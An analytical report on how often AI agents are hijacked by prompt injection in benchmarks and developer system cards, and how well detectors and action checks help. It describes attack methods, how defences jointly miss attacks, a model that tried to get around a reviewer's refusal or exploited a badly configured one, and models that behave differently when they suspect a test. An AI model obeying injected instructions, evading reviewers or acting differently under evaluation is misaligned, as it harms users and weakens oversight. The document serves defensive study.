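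GPT-5's rank also varied greatly between studies. It was the hardest of six models to hijack on the copied websites but the fourth easiest of 19 at the command line. In a controlled test on the copy of Gmail, the form of the attack mattered far more than which of three models was attacked. Korgul and colleagues used the same persuasive texts with either a button or a link. Buttons worked 46% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, and links worked 6% to 9% of the time.

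Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because undefended agents did badly on them. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average across five models. Llama Guard reduced this to 44.0% and Qwen Guard to 43.8%. Both are general safety filters for chat, and many of the planted instructions were mundane, such as changing a version number. We can therefore infer little from their weak results about detectors trained on injections.

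Telling the agent to ignore instructions in files and program output, and repeating this after each step, cut the rate to 14.3%, a larger change than most of the differences between models in the study. However, the attacks were static, and Nasr and colleagues' search program almost always beat a similar defence, prompt sandwiching.

### Injections on real web pages

Most of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers or competitors wrote for a test. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections already online. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They added more from two services that scan internet servers. The true number is higher, because the search could not find injections that used none of the known phrases.

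Many of these injections come from the site's own operator and target AI crawlers, for example to stop them from using the site's content. Others promote a product or try to influence how a system ranks a job applicant. Almost all contain an explicit instruction to drop the model's task, and 54 templates account for 95% of them.

The researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. They grouped the open models by size and put models of undisclosed size, such as OpenAI's, in a separate group.

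| Models | Runs | Injection obeyed | Injection pointed out | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models obeyed most often, but the large ones did no better than the medium ones. Many runs failed because the page was too long for the model, which could make a model look resistant, but leaving these runs out hardly changes the comparison. The small models then obeyed 5.0% of the time, the medium models 0.7%, the large models 1.3% and the closed models 0.7%.

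The page format also mattered. When the researchers reduced the pages to plain text, the small models obeyed 8.0% of the injections. Markup often shows that a passage was hidden from human visitors, and plain text lacks that clue.

This is the clearest evidence that very weak models are easier to hijack, but it covers only crude, untargeted attacks and a task without tools. Summarizing a page requires no difficult action, so even a small model can complete the attack. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. Khodayari and colleagues give the example of a model that switched to German as the page demanded.

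### Developer, training and thinking

Several smaller studies also found large differences between models but could not attribute them to capability. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial documents such as chemical safety summaries. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on a Claude Sonnet model, 55.8% on GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The small models came from different developers than the large ones, so the gap may not be due to capability. Half of the attacks were in the prompt rather than the source document. Watson and colleagues call the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so it is unclear which model had the lowest rate.

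*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) found a different order among three OpenAI models, whose resistance did not improve steadily from one release to the next. When an untrusted document reached the model unaltered, an instruction inside it hijacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 97% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 68%, and the newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was never hijacked. Rashidi put the operator's instructions and the document into a single user message, so the models had no role tags to separate them. A model trained to rely on those tags could do better in ordinary use.

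A developer's newer model can be much more resistant than its older one for reasons that are unclear. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because 344 of the attacks were originally found by attacking it. But even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the rest would still have worked on it. Google could have changed the model's capability, its security training or both between the two releases.

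Most models in the competition ran without thinking mode, but Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 ran with it. Some evidence suggests that thinking helps a model resist attacks. The replayed attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without, even though 211 of them had been found against the thinking version. If thinking does help, the gap between Haiku and the two larger Claude models would be wider under equal conditions. Thinking also improves scores on many capability benchmarks, so a study that lets only some models think may mistake the effect of thinking for an effect of capability.

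A fair test of capability would apply the same security training to models of different sizes. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this by comparing the 8B and 70B versions of MetaSecAlign with the Llama models they were built from.

| Size | Attacks succeeded before security training | Attacks succeeded after |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The training made a large difference at both sizes. Before it, the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Afterwards, the larger model was hijacked less often, which may mean that more capable models learn more from the same training. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between the trained models is less than four percentage points over about 400 attacks each and could be due to chance. The two Llama models also come from slightly different releases, and all the attacks were static. A stronger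 experiment would use more model sizes and an attacker who adapts to each model.

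## How recent frontier models perform, with and without detectors

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI both include attack success rates for prompt injection, and Anthropic reports many of them with and without its detectors. Outsiders have had little time to test models that are only weeks or months old, so most of the evidence on them comes from these cards, written by the companies that sell the models.

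### The September 2026 releases

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every injection test, but that in some circumstances it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

OpenAI's main internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports large improvements for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later the same month.

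OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the 0.21% may partly reflect how well Astra learned to handle this particular attacker. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker that had not produced any training data, but it does not describe doing the same for the injection tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on another of OpenAI's tests. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task on a computer without internet access, where it could find a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI treats this as a test of how agents communicate with each other, but it also fits the definition of an indirect injection. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions 52% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 11%. Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. OpenAI had revised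 the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of everyday risk. Still, a model that resists more than 96% of one company's standard injections can follow planted instructions more than half the time in a situation those injections don't cover.

### An agent that reads email all day

On 29 September OpenAI added results for "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously and handle a user's email, calendar and purchases. They resemble the assistant in the inbox example, but they don't wait for the user to ask.

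In one test, each agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. The attacker knew the task, the agent's tools and the policy for when the agent must ask for approval. It tried to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attacks in 100 such runs succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests and asked the user.

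A third of the emails in this test were hostile, which might have made the agent more cautious. The other test avoided this problem by having GPT-Red revise a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, with each new version going to an agent that had not seen the earlier ones. None of the 2,638 attempts, across 100 separate series, succeeded.

If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 series of attempts, that limit is 3% per series. The attempts within a series are versions of the same email, so they are not independent and can't be counted as 2,638 separate trials, which would give a limit of 0.11%.

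OpenAI's human testers did find weaknesses. They impersonated colleagues and online services, and their early attempts exposed problems in how the agents disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, retested some of the scenarios and found the problems mitigated in those. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities but considers them acceptable. The attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

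### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best comparison between developers comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with several developers. It adds 28 scenarios to the public competition that supplied the inbox example. In the added scenarios, people looked for injections that cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes a set of 1,130 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. All the models ran with thinking on.

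| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gap between the Claude models and the rest is large, but the order within the Claude family is uncertain. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If Anthropic tried each of the 1,130 attacks once, only two or three succeeded, and one more success could have put Opus 5 behind Mythos 5.

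Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested rival models through their public endpoints, which may have had some. If they did, the rival models alone would presumably have done worse than the table shows. The table omits Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks, so its result would not be comparable.

OpenAI tested Astra, with its safeguards switched on, against a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate on the smaller set was 20.0%, so the choice of attacks and test conditions can noticeably change the same model's result. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion, it would be about 6% on the smaller set, still worse than Opus 5's, but nobody has shown that the two models' results scale in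 the same way.

The three GPT-5.6 models also show that the link between capability and resistance depends on the test. Sol, the most capable, was clearly the hardest to hijack on the Gray Swan benchmark. But on OpenAI's own indirect prompt-injection tests, the order was reversed. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

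### What repeated attempts do

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on an older Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

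The formula overestimates because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If *p*_i is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, the measured rate is

average over *i* of [1 − (1 − *p*_i)^*k*]

and for more than one attempt this is always lower than the formula's result for the average *p*, unless every scenario is equally hard. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios never yield, and that each attempt in the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. The overall success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly the measured figures. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of the scenarios, because other mixtures would fit about as well. But it shows why the curve flattens. After the first few dozen attempts, the easy scenarios have already fallen, and more attempts achieve little in the hard ones.

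Similar attacks have the same effect. If the model ignores an email, it will probably also ignore a slightly reworded copy.

On the current benchmark, the newer models' attack success rates also rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. Opus 5's rate rises from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% after 15, compared with about 3.0% for independent attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rises from 3.1% to 20.0%, compared with about 38%. Comparing Opus 4.5's 4.7% with Opus 5's 0.2% doesn't show how much progress was made between the two models, because the figures come from different benchmarks. Anthropic retired the older benchmark after several consecutive Claude models had nearly perfect scores.

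A low rate per attempt can therefore hide a few serious weaknesses. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, compared with none of the 200 in each of the others. An operator whose agent does similar work to that scenario therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate suggests.

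### One developer's models in four tests

Besides the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic ran three tests that it describes as adaptive. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and each of the 14 computer-use scenarios, and ten in each of 129 browser scenarios. The table shows the results with thinking on and no detectors. The last three columns give the share of attempts that succeeded.

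| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Sonnet 5 was the easiest of the four models to hijack on the Gray Swan benchmark and the hardest in the browser and in coding. Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 in three of the tests, but in the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5.

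Capability alone doesn't easily explain these results. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable, yet browser attacks succeeded more than 30 times as often against Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the injection, so Sonnet 5's low rate isn't a result of overlooking the attacks. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It may have improved its training against browser attacks between these releases, but if so, Sonnet 5's poor result on the Gray Swan benchmark suggests that the improvement didn't fully carry over to other work.

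The attackers also differed between tests. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had been trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. The three newer models' low attack success rates in coding partly reflect how poorly attacks developed against older models transfer to them. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often. In the computer-use test, Shade was optimised directly on the test scenarios. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional human testers.

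Other Claude models have shown equally large differences between settings. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### With and without thinking

Anthropic tested three of the four models both with and without thinking, which allows a comparison within the same model. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. Counted by scenario, attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios with thinking and 60 without, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

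Thinking cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 in computer use from 6.04% to 2.25% and made almost no difference in other settings. For Opus 5, all the differences were small.

Thinking gives a model more chance to check whether an instruction serves the user, but also more chance to find a reason to follow it. Either effect could be stronger, depending on the attack. An operator can't assume that turning thinking on makes an agent safer. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that thinking is always on in Opus 5.5. Developers can only adjust how much effort the model puts into it.

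### What the detectors add

Anthropic's products use detectors, which it calls probes, to inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. That description would fit a text classifier as well as an activation probe. Some products also offer auto mode, which combines the probes with an action classifier that blocks tool calls that seem dangerous.

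The table gives the results with thinking on. The coding and computer-use tests added only the probes, while the browser test added all of auto mode.

| Setting | Model | Attempts succeeded, without | Attempts succeeded, with | Scenarios broken, without | Scenarios broken, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
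| Coding, probes | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
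| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

In coding, the probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In computer use, they stopped only 28% of such attacks against Opus 4.8, and an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in about as many scenarios as without the probes. Small increases, such as from eight scenarios to eleven for Mythos 5, are probably due to chance, since a detector that only blocks text has no obvious way to help an attacker.

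The earlier Opus 4.6 was similarly vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts in the computer-use test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If that test used the same 14 scenarios as the later one, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 11 to 8.

Auto mode did far better. Of 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 in the browser, one succeeded (0.08%). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a success rate of 0.5% with safeguards, perhaps because the company was using different ones at the time. By either figure, the safeguards stopped more than 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

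We can't conclude from these results that probes work better in browsers than in the other settings, because auto mode also includes the action classifier and Anthropic gives no browser results for the probes alone. The browser attackers also had only ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. No attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode succeeded in 129 scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

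The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 5 at zero. That is correct with auto mode, but without any safeguards attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so users who don't use auto mode probably face a risk between the two published figures.

Anthropic's injection results don't include false-positive rates for the probes or the action classifier, or how much of the users' work the agents completed with auto mode on. A detector that blocked every tool result would also have reduced the browser attack success rate to zero. Anthropic's detectors are probably more selective than that, but without these figures outsiders can't tell how much ordinary work the protection interrupts.

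### When the model and the detector miss the same attack

With a detector in front of the model,

attack success rate = P(model obeys) × P(detector misses, given that the model would obey)

The second factor is higher than the detector's overall miss rate if the detector tends to miss the same attacks that fool the model.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of the second factor. For Opus 4.8 it is 2.09/7.03, or 30%, in coding and 5.11/7.14, or 72%, in computer use. With auto mode in the browser it is 0.08/31.5, or about 0.3%, though one success is too little evidence for a precise figure. The estimates are rough because the attackers made new attempts when the detectors were on instead of repeating the same ones.

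A model and its detector will probably miss the same attacks. An injection that reads like an ordinary step in the user's task is hard for either to recognize. If a developer trains both on the same set of attacks, both may also be weak against attacks missing from that set. And if the detector reads the model's internal activity, an injection that the model treats as a legitimate request may produce activity that looks harmless.

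Computer use may be harder to protect because the agent works from what is on the screen. In tests on web pages, Chen and colleagues found that some detectors are much worse with screenshots than with text. Anthropic doesn't say whether that was the problem here.

Even if the failures were independent, a detector might not stop a persistent attacker. If a detector misses 30% of the attacks the model would obey, the attacker needs about 3.3 times as many attempts (1/0.3). In a scenario where 17.8% of attempts would otherwise succeed, this detector lowers the rate to 5.3%, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is still above 99.9%. With a miss rate of 0.3%, the attacker would need more than 300 times as many attempts, which gives the operator far more time to notice and block them.

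Anthropic argues that the two parts of auto mode fail independently, because the probes check what comes in and the action classifier checks what goes out. Checking in both places is sensible, since a carefully worded email may get past the probes and still lead to a payment that the action classifier can recognise as dangerous. But the browser results don't establish that the failures are independent. To test that, Anthropic would have to report how often each part misses an attack and compare the product of the two rates with how often both miss. Independence is least plausible for mild attacks, such as the order to mark an email as read, because both the order and the resulting tool call are inconspicuous.

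### Checking actions and limiting permissions

Checking an agent's actions before they run can still prevent harm after both the detector and the model have failed. Opus 5.5's release adds a classifier that does this for coding agents, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI has a similar component called auto-review, a separate model that judges certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment and can block them.

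For dots, OpenAI tested this reviewer on actions it had edited to be impermissible, with 30 examples in each of six categories. These included sharing private data, deleting files and spending money without approval. The reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Those cases matter most for prompt injection, since an attacker will try to make a harmful action look like something the user wanted. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from its employees' agents to see how many the reviewer would deny, since an action check can raise false alarms, as a detector can.

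A blocked agent may try another way to do the same thing. In a separate OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. If a hijacked agent behaved like Sol, a single refusal might not end the attack.

OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, with rules for when to ask the user before acting. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, to measure the agents' own mistakes rather than their resistance to injections. The policy reduced the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy is only an instruction, so a model that obeys an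 attacker could ignore it.

Limits enforced by ordinary software don't depend on the model's judgement. If the inbox assistant has no tool for sending mail, a marketing email can't make it forward the user's contracts by email, however the message is worded. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions on the user's behalf. An operator can separate the two, for example by letting one agent read the inbox and requiring the user to approve anything that leaves it. This is less convenient, and the user may start approving requests without reading them.

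None of these measures would stop the inbox assistant from leaving the deadline out of its summary, since that takes no tool call. An agent could also pass OpenAI's email tests and still omit a message at an attacker's request, because the harms listed in those tests are disclosures, forwarded mail and payments.

### Who ran the tests

Developers have an interest in good results, and they choose the tests, attackers and settings. They also decide when to replace a test. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because its recent models had nearly perfect scores, and Anthropic gave the same reason for retiring the older Gray Swan benchmark. Replacing a test that no longer distinguishes between models is reasonable, but it makes progress hard to follow from one card to the next.

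Self-reported results are still useful evidence. Anthropic published the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and the 29.7% for Mythos 5, though no outsider could have forced it to. A developer can test its models without their detectors, which outsiders often can't. It can also give the attacker more help than a real one would have, as OpenAI did when it showed GPT-Red the confirmation policy.

Some of the tests in the cards are partly external, because Gray Swan built the benchmark and Shade, but the developers ran or commissioned the tests and published the results. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported on a contest in which people attacked the newest model directly. The contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when its card came out, so that card has no comparable results from people attacking the model across its products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators,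 including the research organisation METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but this is evidence about prompt injection only if they tested for it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs that the model suspected an evaluation in 8.83% of Astra's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The original work, done by several models, showed such signs in 0.75% of runs. These runs didn't involve injections, and OpenAI doesn't report such figures for its injection tests. But a model that suspects a test might treat a strange email more cautiously than in ordinary use. This could also affect tests by outsiders.

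Independent tests have found much higher attack success rates when the attacker had more room to adapt. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers found a working injection against Sonnet 5 in 7% of scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that could revise each injection many times. It succeeded on at least 31% of tasks against every agent, including the one built on Sonnet 5. The tasks, attackers and number of attempts all differed, so the results don't contradict each other. Several of the researchers on the Chen study work at Perplexity, which has its own browser agent.

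Outside testers can have commercial interests too. The company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector by Shi and colleagues, publishes a test called FrontierBreach. It sells defences, so high attack success rates help its business, just as low rates help a model developer's. Its results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but they need the same checks as a system card's, such as how many attempts the attacker had and whether the developer's usual detectors were running. Outside tests of a finished product measure the model and its detectors together. If few attacks succeed, it is unclear whether the model or the detectors stopped the rest. A high success rate can't be compared directly with the rates Anthropic publishes for its models alone.
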